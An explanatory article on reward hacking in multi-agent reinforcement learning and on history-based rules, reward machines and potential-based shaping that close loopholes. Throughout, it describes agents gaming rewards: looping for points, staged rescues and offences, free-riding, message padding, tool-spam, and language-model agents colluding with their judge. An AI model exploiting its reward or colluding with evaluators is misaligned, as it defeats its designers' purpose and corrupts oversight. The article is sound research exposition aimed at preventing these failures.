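# Closing reward-hacking loopholes in multi-agent learning with hand-written rules about past conduct

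## How groups of learning agents exploit their rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses some for breaking it. After enough attempts, the agent has learned a policy, which is a way of choosing an action from what it observes. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the recorded sequence of what the agent observed and did during it is a trajectory.

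Researchers usually describe this setting as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers. The reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A robot that puts a mug in the sink gets the same reward whether it carried the mug from the table or lifted it out of the sink a moment earlier.

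Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers have long used it for games and simulated robots, and since about 2025 they have also applied it to teams of language models that divide a task among themselves.

### Reward hacking

Designers can seldom specify everything they want, so they reward something measurable that usually accompanies it. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns a high reward as literally specified while defeating the designer's purpose. A loophole is the gap between the specification and that purpose that the agent exploits. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had gathered around 60 examples by April of that year. They attributed the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and warned that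 correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of grid-based test environments, includes a very small example called the boat race. The agent steers a boat around a looped track. Some tiles carry an arrow pointing clockwise, and the agent gets 3 points each time it enters one in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted fast laps, so they also kept a score, hidden from the agent, of clockwise progress minus anticlockwise progress over each 100-step episode.

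If the boat enters an arrow tile, backs off it and enters it again, it earns another 3 points. Repeating this for a whole episode earns as much reward as racing, but the boat gets nowhere. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned high reward, but moved the boat back and forth instead of completing the race. Calling this cheating is a little unfair, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two ways of collecting points.

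The gridworld recreates an earlier case from the video game CoastRunners, where an agent could score more by exploiting a loophole than by racing. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent that found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. These systems are old, but Dharna and colleagues argued in August 2026 that large models trained on internet data have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse.

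### Early cases with several agents

Ng, Harada and Russell reported in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that robot soccer players rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate. This let them touch the ball very often while hardly playing soccer.

A scoring scheme from the same period shows how a designer might avoid this problem. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved an eleven-player team for the simulated league of the RoboCup contest. They used genetic programming, which varies and selects programs by their score instead of adjusting one agent by reinforcement, but the design problem is the same. Goals are far too rare at first to learn from, so the team needed some credit for lesser achievements. In a fuller version of the paper, Andre and Teller explain that a player improved its kicking score when it kicked the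 ball and then saw it roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range. A player vibrating against the ball would gain nothing from that, though they do not present the condition as a cure for vibrating. The condition already has the form of a small rule about the past, since it requires two events in order.

As a second safeguard, they made each item on the list of scores outweigh all the lesser items combined, with winning at the top, so kicking the ball stopped mattering once a team could score goals. The evolved team finished mid-table in 1998.

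Twenty years later, OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. In the initial builds, the play area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The designers put walls around the area and added a penalty. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) reports that an agent received −10 if it strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

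That penalty is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the agent's current position, which is enough to detect running away. Detecting dithering or vibrating requires knowing what the agent did before, because a boat on an arrow tile looks the same whether it has just come round the track or just backed off the tile and returned.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which each agent controls one unit of an army, had a loophole of this second sort. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields, which some units can regrow. The agents learned to spare those units, wait for their shields to recover and then damage the shields again for more reward. To close this loophole, the reward would have to depend on how much damage had already been rewarded, so a penalty on where the agents stand would not have helped.

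### What several agents add

All of these loopholes could in principle catch out a single agent. Others need company.

Free-riding comes from sharing a reward. Suppose a team finishes a task with reward R, and its average reward on such tasks is R̄. The simplest training scheme credits every decision by every member with R − R̄, so an agent that did nothing in a successful run gets the same encouragement as the agent that did the work. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of methods for training teams of large language models (LLMs), Zhang (2026) adds that the problem probably gets worse in longer runs, because one final number has to cover more decisions. This argument is heuristic, and Zhang doesn't say how fast the problem grows.

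Agents that share a reward do not always idle. Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek teams with a shared reward divided their labour when hiding. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. However, the number of boxes locked per hider fell by more than a third in pairs and by more than half in trios. Some of this drop may be due to slacking, or there may have been too few boxes within reach, but the totals alone are not enough to tell.

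A group can also evade a rule by splitting a forbidden sequence of actions between agents. Suppose a warehouse rule penalizes any agent whose own record shows that it switched off an alarm and then opened the storeroom. If one agent switches off the alarm and another opens the storeroom, neither record contains the forbidden sequence, and both agents benefit if they share a reward. The agents don't need to plan or communicate, because training can reinforce the combination after it occurs by chance. This weakness follows from how the rule is written, and designers who keep a separate record for each agent have to account for it.

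Collusion is better documented. PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, uses three learners. One, the designer, creates environments in which the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to perform. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is meant to lead it to tasks that are achievable but that the protagonist hasn't yet learned. Dennis and colleagues tried this with simulated robots, letting the designer change the resistance of a joint while the robot moved. Dharna and colleagues report that the designer appeared to tell the two robots apart, pushing noticeably harder against the protagonist and making things easier for the antagonist. The gap in scores widened and the training failed.

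It is not fully known how the designing agent told the two robots apart. The robots may have drifted into different situations, which would have let it identify each one. The antagonist may also have learned to return to situations that the designing agent could recognise, but that is conjecture. The reward clearly gave these two agents an incentive to cooperate, although the method relied on their independence.

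Then there is the fact that everyone else keeps learning. A single agent trains against an environment that mostly stays put, whereas in hide-and-seek each side's progress changed the task for the other. Baker and colleagues counted six stages:

- Seekers chased and hiders ran.
- After about 25 million episodes the hiders were building forts out of boxes.
- Some 75 million episodes later the seekers used ramps to get in.
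- Within a further 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them.
- By 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the fort.
- The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Seekers could ride a box only because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box in an agent's grip moved with it. This flaw was there from the start, but it became worth exploiting only after the hiders had locked the ramps, which were an easier way in. An inspection halfway through training would therefore presumably have missed it.

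The reward curve is not a reliable warning sign either. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Emergent tool use*, cautions that reward in a multi-agent setting is an ambiguous indicator of whether agents are improving evenly or have stagnated. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box riding, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock every box.

### Five failures in teams of language models

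In many of the newer systems, a language-model agent called the orchestrator divides up a task and creates subagents to do the parts. Zhang's May 2026 survey lists five kinds of reward hacking that recur in work on such teams. Zhang notes that researchers have reported all five and directly measured at least two. The survey covers a curated selection of 84 works, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

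Pseudo-parallelism is the exploit most specific to systems in which an orchestrator directs subagents. An orchestrator that earns a bonus for running subagents in parallel can create subagents that do nothing useful. The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed the reward for its model Kimi K2.5 partly to prevent this. Free-riding also reappears when a subagent contributes almost nothing but receives an equal share of the credit. One remedy in the survey estimates each agent's marginal contribution using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

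In two of the failures, agents earn reward by doing more than the task needs. In communication padding, a model scores the messages that agents send one another, and the agents write longer messages to get partial credit. In tool-spam, agents earn reward for successful calls to tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, so they make many unnecessary calls. Designers can fix both by basing the reward on results. They can reward how the debate was resolved rather than how long the messages were, and reward a tool call only if the task then went well.

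The fifth is verifier collusion, in which a language model from the same family as the agents judges their work. During training, the judge and the agents drift together until the judge's scores no longer carry information. Most of the responses Zhang found can detect this drift but cannot stop it. An exception is CriticLean, which trains the judge against Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so the judge's standard does not depend on another model's evaluation.

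In every failure on this list except free-riding, the agents exploit a reward that somebody added to make learning easier. With only a single reward at the end of a long run, agents learn slowly and idle ones can free-ride, but each extra reward along the way gives the agents something else to exploit. Zhang suspects that this added exploitation is a substantial problem, because studies of methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller improvements than studies of methods with few, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

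### A written rule or a learned judge

There are two broad ways to close such loopholes without giving up on rewards altogether.

A history rule is a hand-written condition on earlier actions or events that changes the present reward or the actions an agent may take. In the boat race, a designer could award points for an arrow tile only if the boat had passed the other arrow tiles since the last award. Moving back and forth over one tile would then earn nothing after the first visit. Designers can write such conditions with formal tools such as reward machines, which track selected past events.

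The other is a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to score or classify conduct in place of the written rule. The argument for using one is that people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. For the boat race, people might watch pairs of short recordings and pick the one that shows better racing. A model would learn to predict their choices, and its score for a new recording would become the agent's reward.

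## How to write a reward that depends on past conduct

An invented example shows how a history rule works and how agents can get around it. Three robots, A, B and C, work in a warehouse. Occasionally one falls over and can't get up alone, so the designer gives the team a shared reward of 10 points whenever one robot sets another back on its feet. Training credits each robot with the full 10 points.

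Natural falls happen about once every 100 steps, so robots that only help earn about 10 points per 100 steps. But A can also knock C over and pick it up again in 5 steps. Doing this 20 times in 100 steps earns the team 200 points. Training will reinforce this cycle once the robots happen to find it, because the reward depends only on the rescue, not on what made C fall.

The obvious patch is a history rule under which a rescue earns nothing if the rescuer pushed the victim. A can then no longer earn points by both pushing and rescuing C, but A can still push C and leave the rescue to B, just as one agent could switch off the alarm and another open the storeroom. This accomplice loophole is easy to learn because the robots share the reward. If only the rescuer earned the points, A would gain nothing by pushing C unless B later did the same for A, and separate learners would probably take much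 longer to discover that arrangement.

The designer could widen the rule so that a rescue earns nothing if any teammate pushed the victim. That closes the accomplice loophole, but it also denies the reward to innocent rescuers. If A accidentally backs into C in a narrow aisle, B earns nothing for helping C up. If helping also takes time away from rewarded work, B will learn to leave C on the floor.

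The wider rule also covers only pushes. If C lies down on purpose and B picks it up, no push has occurred, so the team again earns 200 points per 100 steps.

The warehouse example extrapolates from behaviour seen in two published experiments, neither of which involved an agent harming a teammate for a rescue bonus. The StarCraft agents waited for enemy shields to regrow so that they could earn the reward for dealing with them again. In an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop, undoing its own progress and then collecting the reward again.

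### Reward machines

To apply either version of the rule, the designer needs something that stores who pushed whom. One standard tool is the reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define as a finite-state machine that takes in events and puts out rewards. The simpler of their two versions has these parts:

- a finite set of machine states U, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some terminal states that end the task
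- a set of events that matter for the reward
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the events in the set σ have just occurred
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the number of points for that transition.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to the environment. At every step, it takes the environment's old state, the action and the environment's new state, and returns the events that occurred. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot earns 1 point for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Reaching the office earns nothing while the machine is in its starting state. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a second state, in which reaching the office earns the point. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode without reward.

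For the wider warehouse rule, the part of the machine that concerns robot C has two states, "clear" and "pushed", and starts in "clear":

- If a teammate pushes C over, the machine moves from "clear" to "pushed" and the reward is 0.
- If a teammate rescues C while the machine is in "clear", it stays there and the reward is 10.
- If a teammate rescues C while the machine is in "pushed", it returns to "clear" and the reward is 0.
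- Any other event leaves the state as it was and earns 0.

The return to "clear" matters. Without it, one accidental push would make every later rescue of C worthless.

Robots A and B each need the same two states, so the complete machine has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The narrower rule, which withholds the reward only from a rescuer that pushed the victim, needs more memory because the machine has to store who pushed whom. Three robots form six ordered pairs (A pushed B, B pushed A, and so on), and one yes-or-no bit for each pair gives 2⁶ = 64 states. Some of these combinations may never occur, for example if no robot can push one that is already down.

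With ten robots, one bit per victim gives 1,024 states, while one bit per ordered pair gives 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. A computer can easily store 90 bits, but a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every machine state could never visit all 2⁹⁰ states. The wider rule is harder to evade and needs far fewer states. Its main disadvantage is to the innocent rescuer.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine, because it has a finite set of states, can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It therefore can't keep an unlimited count of how many times an agent has reached a state. For example, a designer couldn't write a machine that rewards a robot only while its rescues outnumber its pushes, if both totals can grow without limit. A machine can keep a capped count, so a rule that rewards at most three rescues per shift needs only four states,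 for zero, one, two and three rewarded rescues so far.

Ordinary reward machines also output fixed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces each fixed reward with a probability distribution, so the same sequence of events can earn slightly different rewards. In the paper's example, an agent sells ore at a market where prices fluctuate.

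The labelling function may be the weakest part. Someone has to decide which contacts count as a push, and a robot could leave a pallet where C will trip over it without triggering the push event. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a kind of machine that needs no separate labelling function, and an algorithm that learns such a machine from experience. That saves work, but it doesn't settle whether leaving the pallet there counts as a push. An algorithm that infers a machine from the rewards an agent receives recovers the existing reward function, including any loopholes.

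### Why the learner has to see the machine's state

Suppose C is on the floor and B is next to C. A rescue will earn 10 points if C fell naturally and 0 if a teammate pushed C. If B observes only the warehouse, the two situations look identical, so B can learn only the average reward. If half of all falls follow a push, that average is 5 points, which is wrong in both cases.

The usual solution is to let the policy observe the machine's state u as well as the environment's state s. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward may be non-Markovian in s alone but is Markovian in the pair (s, u), so ordinary learning algorithms apply. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) shows that an agent acting on this combined state needs no further memory to act optimally. In the paper's treasure-hunting example, an agent that finds a map and then visits two jewellers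 earns 10 for the map, 60 at the first shop and 0 at the second, because it has already sold the map. The machine's state records that sale, which can't be inferred from the agent's position.

Robots that see only part of the warehouse need more than this. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, repeat the condition from earlier work under which adding the machine's state makes such a problem Markovian. Given the current observation, machine state and action, the rest of the history must not improve a prediction of the next observation or reward. The warehouse machine would meet this condition for reward but not for observations, because it does not record where an unseen robot has gone.

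Showing the robot the machine's state makes the reward learnable, but also makes it easier to abandon the victims of accidental pushes. A robot that can see that rescuing C earns nothing can learn to pass C by while still helping other colleagues.

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the effect of showing agents their progress. Agents moved around a grid of rooms whose doors opened only while an agent stood on a matching button. Each had a task such as "reach token 6 and then token 8", written as a finite-state machine, and the team succeeded only if every agent finished. In one version, the agents saw an updated machine for every task at each step, so after token 6 the task became "reach token 8". In the other, they had to track progress themselves with a recurrent neural network, which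 carries information from one step to the next.

In both layouts with two agents, no policy that had to remember its own progress succeeded more than 50 percent of the time. In one of these layouts, agents that saw the updated machines succeeded in 82 or 86 percent of test episodes, depending on how the network encoded the tasks. These agents also received an extra reward for completing their own part. Without it, even agents that saw the machines settled on poor policies, so seeing the machines was necessary here but not enough.

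*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) reports a similar finding in a task without a reward machine. Two agents each have a door to unlock, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. The paper calls this drop a hidden gift because an agent sees only the nine squares around it, and one that finds the key can't know whether the other agent left it there.

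Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, including several designed for teams. All nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, although every policy contained a recurrent network. Letting agents see whether their own door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't help. Malenfant and Richards then added each agent's last action to its observation, so that the network received a record of the agent dropping the key. Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when good results follow them, now opened both doors far more often than chance. Their results still varied widely between runs, and the three team-specific methods given the same information continued to fail.

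This result supports showing agents the relevant past, but less clearly than the token experiment does. The extra input was a raw record of one action, and the recurrent network still had to learn which part of the record to keep. The other methods still failed, so missing information was only one of the obstacles. Malenfant and Richards got steadier results by adding a correction to the learning rule that accounts for how the shared reward changes as the other agent learns.

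### Dividing a machine among a team

A single reward machine for the whole team is the safest design against robots that help each other exploit the reward, because it records every robot's pushes. The simplest way to train with it is to treat the team as one large agent, but the number of joint states and actions then grows exponentially with the number of robots. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed splitting the machine instead.

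In Neary and colleagues' main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier. It presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to a green button, which in turn lets agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 then stand together on a red button, and the barrier opens. To make a smaller machine for agent 1, Neary and colleagues list the events it needs to know about, which are those involving the yellow button, the red button and the goal. They then merge any states of the team's machine that are separated only by events outside that list. Agent 1's machine does not include the green button, since pressing it is only a step towards pressing the red one.

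Each agent can then train on its own small machine. Neary and colleagues give conditions under which success on every part guarantees success for the team. In a task where two agents had to meet, training this way was more than ten times faster than training one central learner. It also worked with ten agents, whereas two other methods that trained agents separately failed to learn the task in the time allowed.

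The same procedure could reopen the accomplice loophole. If robot B's list omits pushes by A, the states "clear" and "pushed" merge in B's machine, and it can no longer distinguish a real rescue from a staged one. Each potential rescuer's list therefore has to include every teammate's pushes. Neary and colleagues also assume that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and actions. That assumption fails when robots can knock one another over, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

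### Making the cycle worthless without memory

There is also a way to remove the profit from pushing without storing any history. Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reported the vibrating soccer players, studied rewards that a designer adds to speed up learning. They showed that one form of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For a move from state s to state s′, it is

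F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Researchers call this use of Φ potential-based shaping.

In the warehouse, the designer could drop the 10-point bonus and set Φ to −10 for each robot on the floor and 0 when all the robots are standing. Let γ be 0.99. A push takes the potential from 0 to −10, so it earns 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9 points. Each of the next three steps, with C still down, earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. The rescue on the fifth step earns 10. After discounting, these rewards add up to −9.9 + 0.294 + 9.606 = 0.

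The cycle is worthless no matter who pushes and who rescues, and also if C lies down on purpose. B also earns 10 points for helping after an accident, because the reward doesn't depend on the cause of the fall.

The calculation works for any sequence of states because each state's potential is added when the agents enter the state and subtracted when they leave it, with the same discount both times. These terms cancel except for the starting state's potential, so shaping changes the total by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agents do. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

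However, leaving C on the floor forever also totals zero. The push earns −9.9, and the 0.1 earned on every later step adds up to 9.9 after discounting. Shaping can help robots discover sooner that rescuing is worthwhile, but the main reward has to make it worthwhile. The main reward might already do so if the robots earn points for deliveries and a fallen robot delivers nothing. Otherwise, the designer could subtract 1 point for every step a robot spends on the floor. A push-and-rescue cycle would then lose 4 points, and a quick rescue after a natural fall would save points.

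Neither of these rewards needs a record of who pushed whom. The designer needs a history rule to reward the same state differently depending on how it came about, for instance by giving a bonus to helpful robots but not to one that caused the fall.

When several agents learn together, there may be no single best policy, because the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes the total reward of each of an agent's possible policies by the same amount, so its best response stays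 the same.

The proof doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe route worth 9 points or a risky one, where the pair earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the risky route in 72 percent of runs. A potential that favoured coordination raised that rate to 100 percent. One that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to zero, but those agents learned to take the safe route, which is also an equilibrium, rather than to mismatch.

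A fourth set of agents received bonuses that didn't follow the formula, including 30 points for reaching the mismatch state. They learned to mismatch because the 30-point bonus was larger than the 10-point loss. The warehouse's original rescue bonus has the same flaw.

Devlin and Kudenko noted in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that the existing proofs assume a potential that stays fixed over time, so a designer who adjusts it during training can't rely on them. A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can also prevent agents from learning it. In one of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and a wrong step reset their position. Five types of network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. When each wrong step also subtracted 1/128 of a point, all five dropped to zero, although the optimal policy was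 the same. That penalty wasn't potential-based, but a designer might well attach a similar small deterrent to pushing. Robots might then learn to avoid the penalty by keeping well away from one another, and so fail to rescue anyone.

### Whether patching can ever be complete

The warehouse designer has patched one loophole after another. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a reward has no loopholes. They compare the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with the proxy that the agents receive. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

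In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

Even that second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 90 percent of the time, gets 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

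Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each non-constant reward has one fixed direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in the frequencies improves one reward and worsens the other. The agent can make such a change because it can adjust its probabilities by any small amount. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, since that set still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

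The theorem covers Markovian rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. Adding a reward machine's state to the environment's state makes a history rule Markovian, and the combined set of states is still finite. The theorem therefore applies to the patched reward if the true reward can also be written in terms of these combined states. The patch "no reward if a teammate pushed the victim" corrects the ranking of some policies but leaves others misranked, such as those in which C lies down on purpose. More patches can shrink the set of misranked policies, but they can't empty it unless the reward ranks every policy as the designer would.

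This is weaker than it may sound, because a reward counts as hackable if it misranks any two policies, even if training never comes near them. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which a policy with a low proxy reward has a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight each misranking by how likely training is to encounter it. A designer can therefore judge a patch by whether the remaining loopholes are hard to reach and do little harm when agents reach them.

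The result applies to learned judges too, since the proof doesn't depend on where a reward function came from. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend testing a policy trained on such a reward before deploying it.

However, they found that when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They therefore suggest limiting which policies are possible or how hard training optimizes the reward. For example, a shield that blocks pushing would remove the push-and-rescue cycle. The robots could still vary the probabilities of their remaining actions, though, so the theorem would still apply to whatever the shield allows, including C lying down on purpose.

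## Punishing taboo breakers: a written mark and a learned classifier

A designer can also leave enforcement to the agents by rewarding them for punishing one another. Agents that earn points for punishing offences can then stage offences, just as the warehouse robots that earn points for rescues can stage falls. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a game that rewards punishers well but in which a staged offence loses points. They wanted to explain why human societies enforce so many rules with no practical benefit, such as rules about hairstyles. Their scheme is also a history rule, which the agents themselves enforce.

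### A poison that acts too late

Each population in the game has 12 agents, each with its own neural network and reward. Eight of them, drawn at random, play in each 1,000-step episode. They move around a small two-dimensional world, see only their surroundings, and earn 4 points for every berry they walk onto. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back fast enough that the agents hardly compete for them.

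Pink berries are poisonous. They earn 4 points like the others, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, and from then on each berry the agent eats earns only 1 point. This drop in reward is the only sign of poisoning. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and met other agents, so the learning algorithm can't easily trace the loss to the pink berry. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem.

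The remedy is to make some berries taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the environment marks the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view. The agent can't see its own mark. Any agent can fire a beam at a nearby agent, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has a mark, the shooter also gains 35 points and the mark disappears.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Both together |
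|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The mark is a reward machine with only two states for each agent. It gives the offender a quick penalty in place of the slow, confusing one from the poison. Policing doesn't have to be perfect to deter offenders. An agent that gains 4 points from a taboo berry and risks losing 35 loses points on average if others punish it more than about 11 percent of the time.

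### Why staging an offence loses points

Suppose agents A and B work together. A eats a harmless taboo berry and earns 4 points. B then punishes A, which costs A 35 points and earns B 15. Between them they have

4 − 35 + 15 = −16.

If they take turns as offender, each loses an average of 8 points per staged offence. The loss is larger when compared with honest foraging, because A could have earned the same 4 points from an ordinary berry without the punishment, which takes 20 points from the pair. If the taboo berry is the poisonous one, A's later berries are also worth less.

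The general condition follows from the same sum. Let g be what the offender gains from the offence, f the fine, b the bounty and c the punisher's cost. The pair's total is g − f + b − c, so staging loses points whenever

b < f + c − g.

In this game the upper limit is 35 + 20 − 4 = 51. The lower limit is c = 20, because nobody gains directly by punishing unless b is greater than c. The actual bounty of 35 is almost exactly halfway between the two.

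With a bounty of 60, B would net 40 points from each punishment, and the pair would gain 4 − 35 + 40 = 9 points per cycle, more than from two ordinary berries. As with the warehouse robots, agents that share a reward would learn this cycle more easily than agents with separate rewards, because A alone loses 31 points each time it plays the offender.

The points charged for firing the beam protect the game from staged punishments. The bounty equals the fine, so 35 points pass from offender to punisher. If firing took no points, a pair would finish each cycle with the 4 points from the berry, the same as if it had eaten an ordinary one. Köster and colleagues point out that every punishment lowers the group's total reward, but they give a different reason for making the charge high, which is to keep agents from punishing too readily.

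Clearing the mark limits how much agents can earn from one offence. Otherwise several agents could each collect 15 points from the same offender, which would lose 35 points every time. Clearing it would matter even more with a bounty of 60, because if the mark stayed, a pair could earn 60 − 20 − 35 = 5 points from every shot without A having to eat another taboo berry.

The condition deals only with willing accomplices. If B could push A onto a taboo berry and then punish A, B would net 15 points, and A's loss would not deter B. Agents can't do this in the foraging game, but the warehouse robots could knock one another over. A bounty is therefore safest for offences that agents can't force on one another.

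The same problem arises in human law. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends keeping a whistleblower's reward below the wrongdoer's sanction, because otherwise the two could break the law together and share the difference. This is the condition above with g and c set to zero. When the offence is profitable, the reward has to be lower still. With a fine of 35, a gain of 4 and no cost for reporting, a reward of 33 is below the fine but still leaves the pair 2 points ahead.

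Paying a fixed share of the fine is a simple way to keep the reward for a tip below the fine itself. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), experience in financial regulation suggests that such payments can bring in many more good tips.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026), a proposal for stopping collusion among agents with physical bodies, sets the reward at the limit. Every agent pays a deposit as a pledge of honesty, and an agent that reports colluders receives the sum of their deposits. The reporter also pays a separate deposit, which it loses if its evidence is invalid. This discourages false accusations, but a group that stages a real offence can supply valid evidence and, on these payments alone, would get back what it lost.

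### What one taboo achieved and what a second added

Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboos, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with that taboo plus another on a harmless berry. They trained 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. With a taboo on that berry, agents soon spent less time poisoned than those without one. After the initial learning period, the group also earned more total reward than a group without rules, even after subtracting all the reward lost to punishment.

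Adding the harmless taboo further reduced the time agents spent poisoned, even though it made them spend effort punishing something that did no damage. Agents with both taboos also ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many of the berries around them were taboo.

The gain in total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one taboo in periods four, five and six, but only the differences in periods four and five remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The harmless taboo therefore sped up learning, but there is no good evidence that groups with it had earned more by the end of training.

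The second taboo seems to help by giving agents more practice at punishing. The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, which hurts everyone. They then got better at finding and hitting marked ones, and only later began to eat fewer taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo it broke, so a second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on. Agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately, but they learn this faster when punishment is quick and reliable.

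To test this explanation, Köster and colleagues took agents from various points in training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single object, where it could act but not learn. Agents from the populations with two taboos shot a marked agent more readily and ate the pink berry less readily. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those whose agents shot the marked agent most readily early in training later avoided the pink berry best, with a correlation of −0.86 between early shooting and later eating. With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant. Those populations all punished a lot and ate little poison, so they varied less.

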